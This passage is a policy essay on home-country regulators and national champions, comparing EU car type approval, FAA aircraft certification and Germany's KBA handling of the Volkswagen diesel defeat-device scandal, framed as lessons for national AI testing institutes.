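# Home-country regulators and national champions in car and aircraft certification, with lessons for AI institutes

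## How cars and aircraft are approved and why foreign states rely on the home regulator

A public authority must approve the design of a new airliner, or in Europe a new car, before it goes on sale. Other states usually accept that approval with little testing of their own. The authority is often the home regulator, meaning the one in the state where the manufacturer is based. Governments now test advanced AI models from their own countries' companies, and other states may come to rely on the results. It therefore matters whether a home regulator judges a leading national company as strictly as it would any other.

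Most of the evidence comes from two failures. Germany's approval authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), approved diesel cars that polluted far more on the road than in the official test. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed. The two authorities worked under quite different rules about who picks the regulator, who does the testing and who can undo a wrong approval.

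### Type approval of cars in the European Union before 2018

Until the reform of 2018 took effect, cars reached the EU market under *Directive 2007/46/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007). Its central procedure was type approval, in which a member state certifies that a vehicle model meets the rules and the maker may then sell every car of that model. A new model must meet more than 70 technical, safety and environmental requirements, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). Makers usually collect separate certificates for components and systems before they apply for approval of the whole vehicle, and the authority that handles emissions may differ from the one that approves the car.

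A manufacturer could submit only one application per model, in only one member state, but it did not have to choose its own. *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017), which presents what a European Parliament committee learned after the diesel scandal, found that geography and history often decided the choice. Speed, fees, language, technical specialism and the minimum set of tests also mattered. The 28 national authorities interpreted the common rules differently, so a manufacturer was free in principle to look for the most flexible interpretation, a practice known in the trade as "type approval hopping". *Fitness Check of the Legal Framework for the Type-Approval of Motor Vehicles* (2013), a study by the consultancy CSES for the European Commission, found that hopping existed but saw no indication that it was widespread. A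 European carmaker that went to its home regulator therefore did so largely out of habit, and it could take its next model elsewhere.

The next body in the process was the technical service, a testing organisation that the approval authority designates to carry out or witness the tests. Although it legally acts on the authority's behalf, the manufacturer usually chose and paid it. Gieseke and Gerbrandy found that authorities could challenge the choice but seldom did. Many tests took place in the manufacturer's own laboratory while technical service staff watched. Some technical services had manufacturers as part-owners, and others sold carmakers advice on how to pass. A technical service that ran extra tests on its own initiative would have had to pay for them and might have damaged its relationship with a client.

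Whether the money changed the results is disputed. The Commission told the inquiry that it had no concrete evidence of conflicts of interest. Authorities and technical services denied that the fees affected their independence, and manufacturers in other regulated sectors in the EU also commonly pay for their own compliance. But Gieseke and Gerbrandy also found that authorities very rarely used their power to audit technical services, which makes the lack of evidence less reassuring. The link between fees and funding is less direct at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which certifies car emissions. The EPA passes applicants' fees to the Treasury, and Congress then funds the agency.

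If the model passed the tests, the authority issued the certificate. The manufacturer then supplied each car with a certificate of conformity, its own declaration that the car matched the approved model, and buyers could register the car anywhere in the EU. This is mutual recognition, the rule that an approval granted in one state binds the others. The directive forbade member states to restrict the sale or use of a compliant car on any ground the directive covered. Authorities hardly ever refused approval outright, because a manufacturer that expected a refusal would stop the process. An authority that did refuse had to tell its counterparts in other member states. Member states disagreed about whether the manufacturer could then apply to another authority, and some asked only for a written declaration that no authority had already refused the model.

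Only the authority that had granted an approval could withdraw it. The European Parliament and Council left the other states with narrow remedies:

- A state that could show that new cars departed from the approved model could ask the granting state to check. The granting state had up to six months to act, and if it disputed the finding, the two were to try to settle the matter, with the Commission consulting where necessary.
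- A state could refuse to register new cars for up to six months, even cars that complied with the rules, if they posed a serious risk to road safety or seriously harmed the environment or public health.

Neither remedy applied to the millions of cars already on the road. According to the European Commission's *New EU type-approval rules for safer and cleaner cars* (2018), neither the Commission nor any state except the one that had approved the car could start a recall under the old system. Every member state had a duty to check products already on sale, known as market surveillance, but the Commission described these checks as "virtually non-existent". An error by the KBA therefore affected every other member state where the car was sold, and only the KBA could fully correct it.

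### Why other states accepted the arrangement

In a 2016 announcement carried by EUbusiness, the Commission said the system was based on "mutual trust". Countries also had practical reasons to accept one another's approvals. CSES put the administrative cost of approving one model, including staff, tests and fees, at €0.7 million to €1 million. That is a small sum for a large carmaker to pay once, but repeating the process in 28 countries would cost roughly €20 million to €28 million a model and could cause delays in each country.

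Expertise was scarcer than money, and a small country that doubted a German approval had almost nobody who could check it. CSES estimated that the member states together had the equivalent of 700 to 1,000 full-time staff working on type approval, with over 85 percent of them in Germany, Italy, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. The other 22 member states at the time shared 150 people at most, or about seven each.

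The consultancy CSES interviewed 77 officials, manufacturers, testers and campaigners, ran three surveys, and concluded in March 2013 that the framework needed no major overhaul. National authorities said they wanted more staff, but CSES did not consider the shortage a major weakness. It did warn, two and a half years before the diesel scandal broke, that the gap between test results and emissions on the road threatened the credibility of the whole system.

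### Type certificates for aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer cannot choose or switch its regulator. The authority of the state where the company designs the aircraft issues the type certificate, which approves the design. The FAA does this for Boeing, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does it for Airbus. Boeing and the FAA must therefore deal with each other for decades, since Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners and only the FAA can issue the first certificate for its designs.

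The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) describes three stages of certification in the United States. Before issuing a type certificate, the FAA reviews engineering data and carries out inspections and tests to establish that the design meets safety standards. A production certificate then allows the manufacturer to build the aircraft in series. Finally, each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate when it leaves final assembly, which is stricter than the carmaker's own declaration of conformity.

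The first stage requires considerable judgement. When a design has novel features that the standards do not address, the FAA writes "special conditions" to secure an equivalent level of safety, and it has done so more often as cockpit automation has advanced. When a manufacturer modifies an existing aircraft, the FAA may amend the old certificate if it considers the change too small to need a substantially complete new investigation. It can also waive some requirements for a changed design if the applicant demonstrates equivalent safety by other means. Amending a certificate spares engineers from proving again that an unchanged wing is sound, but it also means that how much new investigation a modified aircraft gets depends heavily on how large the FAA judges the change to be.

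Employees of the manufacturers make many of the findings on the FAA's behalf, an arrangement that Congress has encouraged. These employees have closer ties to the applicant than even a European technical service does. A type certificate normally stays valid indefinitely. The FAA can suspend or revoke it but rarely does, and deals with most faults that appear in service through airworthiness directives, which order airlines to inspect, repair or replace something.

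A foreign state must also approve the design before it can put the aircraft on its own register. Its authority does this by validation, which means accepting the home regulator's type certificate. How much the authority checks for itself varies and is set by bilateral agreements. Under the agreement between the United States and the EU, in force since 2011, EASA can accept simple changes to an American design without technical review. For a new or heavily modified design, it concentrates on selected matters, such as novel features and points where European and American rules differ, and relies on the FAA for the rest.

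EASA's legal position towards the FAA is much stronger than a Portuguese or Polish authority's was towards the KBA, because EASA makes its own decision and can ask questions, impose conditions or refuse approval. How useful that independence is depends on staff and information. Only a handful of authorities have experience certifying large airliners, and a validating authority that relies on the home regulator's findings also adopts any mistakes in them.

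### Self-certification of cars in the United States

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve the safety of cars before they are sold. Instead, *49 USC 30115* requires the manufacturer to certify to the dealer, on delivery, that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, and forbids it to do so if reasonable care would have shown the certificate to be false. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the agency selects models every year, buys the cars from ordinary dealerships and sends them to independent laboratories under contract. If a car appears to fail, NHTSA opens an investigation, which can lead to a recall and, if the manufacturer resists, to a public hearing and a formal finding of noncompliance.

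Under this system, the government hires and pays the laboratory, which tests a car that any customer could have bought. European type approval relied on pre-production vehicles supplied by the manufacturer. Because the agency did not approve the car before sale, an official who finds a fault does not have to admit that the agency made a mistake. But the people CSES consulted in Europe did not want self-certification, because they expected more legal uncertainty, more litigation and a need for far more checks after sale.

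Self-certification also gives foreign governments no regulator's approval to rely on, and the United States has declined to rely on other countries' approvals. It stayed out of a 1958 United Nations agreement on vehicle parts because membership would have meant recognising standards written elsewhere, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. and EU Motor Vehicle Standards*. The same study notes that self-certification covers only safety. For emissions, the subject of the diesel scandal, the EPA runs a system of prior approval similar to Europe's.

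### National champions, leniency and capture

A national champion is a company whose success its home government treats as a national interest because of jobs, exports or security. Carmakers and aircraft makers are the standard examples. In 2012, five countries built more than 76 percent of the EU's vehicles, and Germany built by far the most.

Leniency means that an authority examines a product, interprets the rules or enforces them more loosely than it does for comparable products, or than another competent authority would. A weak rule is a bad rule, but it involves no leniency if every authority applies it in the same way to every company.

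Regulatory capture is a regulator's persistent bias towards the interests of the industry it regulates over the public's. Transport & Environment (2016), a campaign group, told the European Parliament's inquiry that no one had asked questions about diesel emissions because the industry had captured its approvers. That may be right, but the lack of questions doesn't prove it, because an authority with too few engineers will also ask none, whether applicants are domestic or foreign. An authority in a country with no car industry may go easy on applicants to win their fees. Only some leniency comes from a wish to protect a national champion, and the way to tell is to look at how the authority treats foreign companies.

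Leniency can enter an approval system at five points:

1. Choice of tests. An authority may confine itself to a fixed and predictable test when the law would let it run others.
2. Reading of the rules. Exceptions and terms such as "equivalent level of safety" need interpretation, and the applicant will offer one.
3. Delegation. People whom the manufacturer pays or employs may do the checking, with thin supervision.
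4. Response to warnings. When outside researchers, foreign authorities or the regulator's own engineers report a problem, the authority has to decide whether to investigate.
5. Penalties. After a proven breach, an authority can withdraw the approval and levy a fine, or it can settle for a voluntary repair.

A hypothetical example shows why a home regulator might be tempted to be lenient. A carmaker sells 80 percent of its output abroad, and the regulator learns that one model pollutes more than the law allows. Withdrawing the approval would cost €500 million in wages, taxes and profits, nearly all of it at home. Leaving the model on sale would do €1 billion of damage to people's health, with €200 million at home and €800 million abroad, in proportion to where the cars are sold. Withdrawal is the better choice if all the victims count, but a government that counts only its own residents would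 be giving up €500 million to save €200 million.

More generally, suppose the home state loses C by acting strictly, while leniency causes total harm H, of which a share s falls at home. If sH < C < H, the home state does better by being lenient, counting only its own losses, even though strictness is better overall. As the company exports more, s falls and this range widens.

Regulators are supposed to apply the law without weighing what the country gains or loses from leniency. A government that does weigh this, and takes a longer view, would also count the damage to its champion if the leniency were exposed. That risk should matter more in aviation, where crashes are public and investigators trace their causes, than with exhaust fumes, where no doctor can link a particular patient to a particular car. Foreign authorities also have incentives, because they answer for victims in their own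 country, lose few jobs by being strict, and in some cases have a rival manufacturer at home. A foreign regulator's harsher verdict is therefore useful evidence that the home regulator was lenient, but not a neutral measure of how lenient it was.

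## How the German authority approved diesel cars before 2015

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the emissions test that European law required before they went on sale, and the KBA approved many of them. The agency relied on one laboratory test, a report from a testing company that Volkswagen had chosen, and technical documents that left out the engine software. KBA staff did not test the cars themselves and had no equipment to do so.

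Two parliamentary inquiries later reconstructed this procedure. The European Parliament's EMIS committee heard 64 witnesses, and Gieseke and Gerbrandy presented its findings in March 2017. A committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, questioned KBA president Ekhard Zinke and several others on 26 January 2017 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Stenografisches Protokoll der 22. Sitzung*, 2017). These witnesses were not under oath, but they were legally required to tell the truth and faced up to five years in prison if they did not.

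### What the KBA received and checked

A manufacturer that wanted the KBA's approval first hired one of the technical services the KBA had designated. Guido Rettig, a former head of the testing company TÜV Nord, told the Bundestag committee that his company submitted quotes for such work and could lose it. He denied that this made the company dependent on carmakers. He said type-approval tests brought in about €3 million to €3.5 million out of total revenue of €1.2 billion. TÜV Nord could have afforded to lose those fees, which were about 0.3 percent of its revenue. But the chairman had asked how much development work the company did for industry, and Rettig did not give a figure for that.

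Rettig acknowledged that a manufacturer could change the battery's weight in the pre-production car it supplied, set certain temperatures and do much else that made the tested car different from the one customers would buy. Klaus Pietsch, who had headed the KBA's approvals section since 2009, saw little problem with this. He said a pre-production car was acceptable for an emissions test if its engine, exhaust treatment and weight matched the planned production model.

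The test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which the EU had last updated in 1997. A technician put the car on rollers in a laboratory at 20 to 30 °C, started the engine cold and followed a fixed sequence of speeds, with the same urban stretch driven four times and then one faster stretch. The test took about 20 minutes. Instruments measured the exhaust, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the airways and help to form ozone. The Euro 5 standard allowed a diesel car 180 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, and Euro 6 cut this to 80. Because manufacturers knew the speeds and temperatures in advance, they could design a car to run much more cleanly during the test than at other times.

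The technical service's report on the results went to the KBA with the manufacturer's description of the car. Pietsch's staff checked that the description was complete and plausible and that the measured values met the limits. Many pages of EU rules specified what the description had to contain, but none required it to mention defeat devices, lawful or unlawful. When a committee member asked how the KBA had looked for illegal devices during approval, Pietsch answered that it had not. He compared the ban on them to the ban on asbestos in brake pads, for which the rules also prescribed no test.

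Nobody examined the engine software. Rettig said it was not part of the type-approval test, and the KBA did not ask manufacturers to disclose it. The KBA could have asked, because the 2007 directive let an approval authority demand further information if it gave reasons, and the German government had told parliament that this extended to engine software. Pietsch said the KBA had never had a reason to ask. Reading the code might not have helped much, because experts told EMIS that engine software was too complex for officials to find a hidden function that way. Changing the test would have been easier. A second run with a warm engine, or at a different temperature, could not have proved that a car had a defeat device, but unexpectedly high emissions would have given the KBA a reason to ask for the software.

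The KBA issued 15,000 to 20,000 approvals a year, or 60 to 80 per working day, although many covered single components or amendments to earlier approvals. Pietsch's section employed engineers and administrators but no lawyers, and the KBA had not owned a test bench at any time since he joined in 1991. He and Zinke both said that the KBA had not checked further because nothing had pointed to cheating. Extra staff would have made little difference as long as the KBA assumed that manufacturers obeyed the ban.

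The committee also struggled to establish who at the KBA was responsible for the ban. Ulrich Lange, a committee member from the governing CDU/CSU group, reminded Zinke that four of his current or former employees had already failed to explain it. Two had worked on checking production cars and knew little or nothing about the subject, a third said he was not a lawyer, and the fourth said he was a lawyer, not an engineer. Zinke replied that the approval section applied the technical rules and that the legal department helped only when asked, but Lange said he still did not understand how the authority worked.

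### How the software recognised the test

A diesel engine forms more NOx when it burns fuel at high temperatures. Exhaust gas recirculation feeds some of the exhaust back into the cylinders, which lowers the peak temperature but produces more soot. Manufacturers can also clean the exhaust after it leaves the engine, either with a trap that stores NOx or with a catalyst that breaks it down using a urea solution. The trap uses extra fuel, and the driver has to refill the urea tank. A manufacturer that turns these systems down outside the emissions test can therefore save fuel, spare the customer some refills or fit cheaper parts.

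A car may have a legitimate reason to detect that it is on rollers. Its driven wheels turn while the car stands still, which could confuse the anti-lock brakes and stability control, so the software has to switch some functions off. Volkswagen used the same kind of detection to control emissions. According to the US notice that made the case public, the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a test on rollers, a car follows a known speed pattern while nobody turns the steering wheel. If the readings fitted the test, the software kept emission control fully active, which in the EA 189, the European engine at the centre of the scandal, meant recirculating more exhaust gas. Otherwise, it switched to a road setting that produced far more NOx.

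Other manufacturers got a similar result without detecting the test. Some reduced emission control when the outdoor temperature fell outside a range close to the laboratory's, a practice known as a thermal window. Others reduced it after about 20 minutes, when the official test would have ended. In May 2016, Felix Domke, a software developer whom the KBA later hired, sent the authority an analysis of a rented Opel Zafira. He had found that the modes that kept NOx low ran continuously in the laboratory test but rarely on the road. For example, the catalyst worked at a much lower rate above 145 km/h, while the official test never exceeds 120 km/h. Domke also criticised cuts in emission control that depended on altitude, engine load and outdoor temperature, and thought the altitude limit for the catalyst made no technical sense.

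### The ban on defeat devices and the engine-protection exception

American regulators had found defeat devices in cars in 1995 and in lorries in 1998, and the EU banned them soon afterwards. Regulation 715/2007 kept the ban in Article 5(2), while Article 5(1) requires manufacturers to build cars that meet the emission limits "in normal use". The regulation defines a defeat device as any element of design that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter and uses it to make emission control less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. A thermal window, which reduces emission control outside a set temperature range, can therefore be a defeat device even if the car does not detect that it is being tested in a laboratory.

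Article 5(2) allows such a device in three situations:

- The manufacturer can justify it as necessary to protect the engine from damage or accidents and to keep the vehicle safe to drive.
- It does not operate beyond what the engine needs in order to start.
- The official emission tests already substantially include the conditions in which it operates.

The engine-protection exception caused most of the problems. It has a legitimate purpose, because soot and condensation can clog the recirculation valve in very cold weather. But Gieseke and Gerbrandy found that some manufacturers switched emission control off below 17 °C. The average temperature in Germany is about 10 °C, so a car with that setting would run with reduced emission control for much of the year. Experts told EMIS that manufacturers could quickly extend recirculation down to about 0 °C, for instance by warming the intake air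 with engine waste heat. The experts saw no plausible reason to switch off traps and catalysts at any outdoor temperature once the exhaust was hot enough.

The exception can protect a manufacturer that fits inferior parts. If a cheap valve clogs below 17 °C, the engine needs protection on a cool day, even though the same engine with a better valve would not. The regulation did not specify whether to judge that need by the valve fitted or by a better one. Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, pointed out to EMIS that manufacturers did not have to use the best available technology before invoking the exception. An authority that takes the chosen parts as given can accept almost any thermal window. It can also find the manufacturer's explanation plausible and close the file without deciding that the device is lawful. To challenge the explanation, it would have to show that a better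 design was feasible, which is difficult because the people who know most about the engine work for the manufacturer.

The European Commission had a mandate to write detailed requirements for the exceptions, but it included none in its 2008 implementing regulation and published guidance only in January 2017. By then manufacturers had been required for nine months to disclose their emission strategies, in files that sometimes ran to hundreds of pages. Arno Klare, a Social Democrat on the Bundestag committee, asked Zinke what the KBA would do if a manufacturer stated in its file that the exhaust treatment could only work between 20 and 25 °C. Zinke doubted that a manufacturer would phrase it that way, and said he knew of no fixed list of criteria for judging the files.

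At a meeting of transport ministers in June 2016, however, the Commission and a majority of member states considered the exception's wording clear and blamed poor enforcement. No member state or manufacturer had asked for clarification before the scandal. In any case, vague wording cannot explain how Volkswagen's software passed approval. An engine that can run on the low-NOx setting in the laboratory test hardly needs protection from it on the road at the same speed and temperature. The KBA also didn't interpret the exception before 2015, because, as Pietsch said, it assumed that manufacturers used only permitted devices. The vagueness mattered more afterwards, when authorities had to judge thermal windows and most accepted the manufacturers' explanations.

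### Warnings before September 2015

The gap between laboratory and road emissions was already known. The Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), began measuring emissions on the road with portable equipment in 2007. Most of the warnings below come from Gieseke and Gerbrandy, while the 2010 German ministry file came up at the Deutscher Bundestag hearing.

| Date | Warning | Who received it |
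|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | Evidence that diesel cars emitted much more NOx on the road than in the laboratory | The Commission and national authorities, during preparation of the Euro 5 and 6 rules |
| 2008 and 2010 | JRC correspondence about possible "strange" emission behaviour | Commission departments for industry, environment and climate |
| 2010 | A file listing measures against manipulation among the ways to cut road emissions | Officials in the German environment and transport ministries |
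| November 2010 | JRC road tests showing average NOx at two to four times the limit, and up to 14 times in individual stretches | Member states and industry at a workshop, then the public in early 2011 |
| April 2012 | A JRC email about a diesel car that met the Euro 5 limits only between 20 and 30 °C | The Commission's industry department, whose reply also went to the environment and transport departments |
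| January 2013 | A letter from the Danish environment minister, who called the timetable for road tests unacceptable | The EU commissioners for industry and environment |
| 2013 | A JRC report mentioning the possible use of "defeat strategies" | The public |

Most of these warnings were about the size of the gap and did not allege that anyone had broken the law. Until September 2015 even the JRC and Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental group that had campaigned on diesel emissions, generally blamed an outdated test that manufacturers had learned to pass. The 2012 email was more specific. The car it described also had a "memory effect", in which the temperature at the start affected the engine for at least 20 minutes. An official in the industry department replied that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating", meaning that the manufacturer had tuned the car to the test. Nobody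 followed up on the exchange, and the department's director-general later said he had not seen it.

How much of this reached the KBA is uncertain. Zinke did not know whether the ministries' ideas from 2010 had arrived there. After the scandal broke, staff at Germany's federal environment agency drafted a statement saying that they had known in principle about the facts the Americans described and had criticised them for a very long time. Pietsch could not recall such a warning, and Zinke did not accept that high road emissions implied manipulation. The statement is ambiguous, because the evidence it mentions is the agency's own estimates of real emissions, which would show a gap between test and road emissions but not the software behind it. EMIS went further and concluded that at least Germany, France, Italy and Luxembourg had evidence of emission controls that responded to test-like conditions.

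Environmental groups also struggled to produce better evidence. Axel Friedrich, who ran emission tests for them, told the Bundestag committee that every laboratory he approached had refused the work. Rettig disputed this and said he believed TÜV Nord had worked for Deutsche Umwelthilfe, though he could not remember what the tests had covered.

### How the cheating came to light in the United States

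The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, tried to show that diesel cars could be clean. It knew that European diesels had high emissions on the road, but it expected the versions sold in the United States to do better because American rules were stricter, with a NOx limit of about 44 milligrams per kilometre. It commissioned researchers at West Virginia University, who fitted portable emissions-testing equipment to three diesel cars in 2013 and drove them on ordinary roads, mostly in California.

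The results appeared in May 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed the official laboratory test. The third car, a BMW X5, generally stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly rural route. Three cars are far too few to describe a market, but the BMW's results showed that a diesel could meet the standard on the road and that the method could detect when one did.

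The EPA and California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, then asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall to update the software. California's engineers tested repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road and found that NOx had fallen only slightly. EPA witnesses told EMIS that some cars also emitted more after a warm start than after a cold one, which was another clue because exhaust treatment works better when hot.

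The regulators finally forced an admission by using their control over future sales. They told Volkswagen that they would not approve its diesels for the 2016 model year until it could explain the results. In early September 2015 the company admitted that the cars contained a defeat device, and on 18 September the EPA issued a notice of violation. The notice covered about 482,000 cars sold in the United States and stated that their NOx emissions in normal driving were up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen then admitted installing the software in 11 million diesel engines worldwide, as *EU parliament urges new checks to stop emissions cheating* (2017) reports.

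American regulators had also missed the device for years. The EPA had certified the cars since the 2009 model year, and outside researchers found the first clear evidence. But the regulators responded with new tests, and US law required manufacturers to disclose and justify changes in how their emission controls worked. European carmakers had no comparable duty for passenger cars until 2016, although the EU had introduced one for lorries after the American cases of the 1990s. Commission witnesses told EMIS they had thought defeat devices were too expensive to develop for cars.

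### The KBA's defence and the two inquiries

The KBA maintained that it had applied the tests that EU law prescribed. Zinke told the Bundestag committee that the rules required the NEDC test and allowed no alternative, and that every car had met the limits in that test. He said he had learned of the American accusations from the television news and had not known the term "defeat device" until then. At first he denied any concrete knowledge of the gap between laboratory and road emissions. Lange then read him an interview from October 2015 in which he had called such differences well known. Zinke replied that he had expressed himself badly, and that the differences were common because weather and driving style affect any engine.

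Pietsch also argued that the KBA had no legal basis for testing cars already on the road without a specific reason, and that parliament would have had to provide that basis in the law governing the KBA. Yet once the scandal broke, the transport ministry simply told the KBA to start testing, at first orally, as he remembered it. The ministry regarded the Volkswagen case as the necessary reason. The main weakness in his argument is that the road measurements of 2010 and 2011 may already have been such a reason.

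Greens/EFA (2016), a party group in the European Parliament, made a similar objection in *German type approval authority "Kraftfahrtbundesamt" leaves many questions open*, its account of an October 2016 EMIS hearing with the KBA. The KBA had run no further tests because it saw no clear sign of defeat devices, but it could not find one without further tests. The group was a political opponent of the German government, but the transcript from Berlin supports its description. At the EMIS hearing, the KBA's representative also called the rules on exceptions and "normal use" too vague to apply, though he did not personally know of the KBA ever raising this with the Commission. His complaint fits poorly with his statement that he had not heard of defeat devices before September 2015, because a vague rule can only deter someone who has tried to apply it.

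EMIS rejected the defence. Gieseke and Gerbrandy agreed that the NEDC could not reveal a defeat device, but found that nothing in EU law stopped authorities from running other tests. The committee concluded that member states, particularly those whose authorities had approved the Volkswagen cars, had broken their legal obligation to monitor and enforce the ban. It also found that most states' failure to investigate the gap was maladministration. It criticised the Commission too, which was responsible for overseeing enforcement and had ignored its own scientists. No authority elsewhere in the EU had searched for defeat devices before September 2015 either, so the finding does not by itself show that the KBA was favouring German companies.

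The Bundestag committee also examined how close the KBA was to the industry. Lange read out an email in which Zinke called Opel's interpretation of the term "defeat device" rather bold, accepted most of its technical explanations and signed off with "industry-friendly greetings". Zinke said he had written it to two close colleagues as a bitter joke, at a time when the press was calling the authority the industry's bedside rug. His explanation is plausible, and an ironic sign-off is weak evidence of capture. His doubt about Opel's legal argument may matter more, since it shows that he could see the problem once someone asked him about it.

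The Bundestag committee split along party lines in its 2017 final report. The majority, from the governing CDU/CSU and SPD, largely cleared the federal government and its agencies, while Die Linke and the Greens attached dissenting opinions. The two inquiries also disagreed about the harm. EMIS cited an estimate that nitrogen dioxide above the EU's air quality standards had contributed to about 72,000 premature deaths in 2012. The Bundestag majority held that nobody could demonstrate a link between deaths and exposure to nitrogen oxides. Researchers at the University of Düsseldorf criticised this position, according to Ddorf-Aktuell's *Düsseldorfer Uni*.

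Both committees had political interests at stake. The Berlin majority was judging its own government's transport ministry, which oversees the KBA. EMIS was less exposed to that conflict, although one of its two rapporteurs, Jens Gieseke, was a German Christian Democrat, from the same party as most of the Bundestag members who cleared the authorities. EMIS also could not compel witnesses to appear, and it complained that national ministries were slow to cooperate.

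## How Germany treated its carmakers after the scandal broke

From 18 September 2015, the German authorities could no longer argue that there was no sign of cheating. Within a month, the KBA ordered Volkswagen to recall its cars. It was more lenient towards other software that reduced emission control on the road. German courts have since ruled that the KBA unlawfully approved such software in the update meant to fix Volkswagen's cars.

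### The commission and the first recall order

Dobrindt, the transport minister, appointed a commission of inquiry on 22 September. According to the ministry's internal report, *Bericht der Untersuchungskommission* (BMVI, 2015), State Secretary Michael Odenwald led the commission, and its members included ministry officials and Zinke, the KBA's president. Zinke was helping to investigate cars that his agency had approved. Georg Wachtmeister, a professor of combustion engines in Munich, advised the commission. Herbert Diess, the head of the VW brand, usually led the employees Volkswagen sent to it.

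KBA (2015), a file that the authorities later released to Deutsche Umwelthilfe, contains some of the early correspondence. On 24 September, officials from the ministry and the KBA spoke to the EPA by phone. An EPA official then advised them by email not to rely on the NEDC alone, because the cars would probably pass it, and to run the cars on rollers in many other conditions. The same day, the KBA received instructions to test diesels from other German and foreign manufacturers too, according to a government answer published by the Deutscher Bundestag.

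The KBA told its European counterparts on 25 September that Volkswagen had admitted manipulating the EU test. It passed on the company's assurance that the newer Euro 6 engine was unaffected, but said it would measure Euro 6 cars itself from 28 September.

On 7 October Volkswagen submitted a repair plan, with slides for a meeting with the minister and the KBA. The slides described the cheating software as "driving-profile recognition" that optimised engine noise and the load on the particulate filter. Volkswagen wanted to remove it in a voluntary service campaign. The administrative court that later reviewed the case recounted that the KBA instead issued a binding order, dated 15 October (Schleswig-Holsteinisches Verwaltungsgericht, 2023). The order classified the software as an illegal defeat device. Volkswagen had to remove it, prove that the cars complied with the law and get the KBA's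 clearance before installing any update in customers' cars. The KBA reserved the right to revoke the type approvals if Volkswagen disobeyed, but left them valid in the meantime.

The decision was quick and stricter than Volkswagen wanted. The case was also easy, because the company had already confessed and could not plausibly claim engine protection as a defence.

### The April 2016 report

The commission published its first report in April 2016. The KBA had tested 53 cars on the official cycle and on altered versions of it, for example with a hot engine or in cooler air, and had measured their emissions on the road with portable equipment. According to Die Welt's *KBA report to exhaust scandal* (2016), 22 of the cars had conspicuously high NOx levels and the technical explanation seemed insufficient. The 22 included American, Japanese and European makes.

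German manufacturers agreed to recall 630,000 Porsche, Volkswagen, Opel, Audi and Mercedes vehicles across Europe, according to Fortune (*Germany Is Asking Carmakers to Recall 630,000 Vehicles Over Emissions*, 2016). The companies were to change the technology that switched off exhaust treatment at certain temperatures. The broadcaster ARD described the recall as voluntary (*German automakers to recall 630,000 cars*, 2016).

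Critics thought the results justified much more. Greens/EFA's *Hearing of Mr Alexander Dobrindt* (2016) counted 48 of the 53 cars as showing clear evidence of defeat devices, because they emitted more NOx after a hot start than after a cold one or used thermal windows without technical need. It listed Opel, Fiat and Hyundai among the makes that reduced emission control below 20 °C, and Audi, Porsche and Nissan among those that did so below 17 °C. The count is the group's own reading of the data, and higher emissions after a hot start do not settle whether an exception applies. The same tests showed that low emissions were achievable, since a Euro 6 Volkswagen Passat and an Audi A3 stayed below 80 milligrams per kilometre in every run.

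The government explained its approach in June 2016 in answers to questions from Green members of parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, *Offene Fragen nach dem Bericht der Untersuchungskommission „Volkswagen“* (2016)). Before a voluntary recall began, the manufacturer had to present its solution and the KBA would run its own tests. NOx emissions had to improve "significantly" compared with the first investigation, while engine power, fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions could not get worse. The members had also asked about deadlines and numerical targets, but the government gave neither.

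The answers show how much the authorities depended on the manufacturers for explanations. The government said it had learned of the conflict between engine protection and emission control only from talks with them about the test results. It had not measured the Opel Zafira on the road, because the weather was too cold and Opel had already confirmed the KBA's other results. But when BMW attributed one high reading to the particulate filter cleaning itself during the test, the KBA checked this against its detailed measurements. And when Mercedes could not explain why an S-Class exceeded the limit up to threefold, the commission planned to test a comparable model.

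The KBA also left cars approved in other member states, including an Audi A6 and a Chevrolet, to the authorities there. This rule could therefore benefit both German and foreign companies.

A voluntary recall let the KBA avoid deciding whether a thermal window was legal. The KBA could order a manufacturer to remove an illegal one, as it had with Volkswagen's test-detecting software, but the manufacturer did not have to change a legal one. Voluntary recalls had practical advantages, because a manufacturer could have fought an order in court while its cars kept polluting. KBA's *Diesel Emission Subject* reports that software updates can cut NOx significantly without new hardware. But owners and foreign authorities did not get a ruling they could use. In May 2016 journalists and Deutsche Umwelthilfe reported illegal defeat devices in Opel cars, and opposition members asked when the government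 would order a recall or withdraw the approval. According to the Deutscher Bundestag, the government replied only that the cars belonged to "Group II", the commission's category for cars with doubtful thermal windows.

Dobrindt tightened the procedure for approving new models. He wrote in a ministry letter that he had instructed the KBA to ask every applicant whether its software reduced emission control to protect the engine (BMVI). A manufacturer that used such software had to disclose how it worked and justify it, and the KBA could run road tests if it had doubts.

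### How the KBA cleared Volkswagen's update

Volkswagen's 2.0-litre engine needed only new software, which the company developed in coordination with the KBA. The KBA sorted the affected cars into groups, and Volkswagen supplied at least one representative car for each. The KBA also tested other cars that it picked itself. Volkswagen also had to list every defeat device it considered legal, and the KBA was to decide whether it agreed.

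Volkswagen applied for clearance of the representative Golf on 22 April 2016, the day the commission's results became public, and received it on 28 April. It applied for the remaining models in that group on 14 June and received clearance on 20 June. The two sides had been working on the update for months, so these short intervals don't prove that the review was superficial. The KBA also recorded in a note on 28 April that the new software contained a thermal window. In the clearance notice of 20 June, it stated that it had found no illegal defeat device and had classified the existing defeat devices as lawful.

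The KBA also had measurements from the clearance procedure, in which it tested a car from the same family on its own road-based cycle at three outdoor temperatures.

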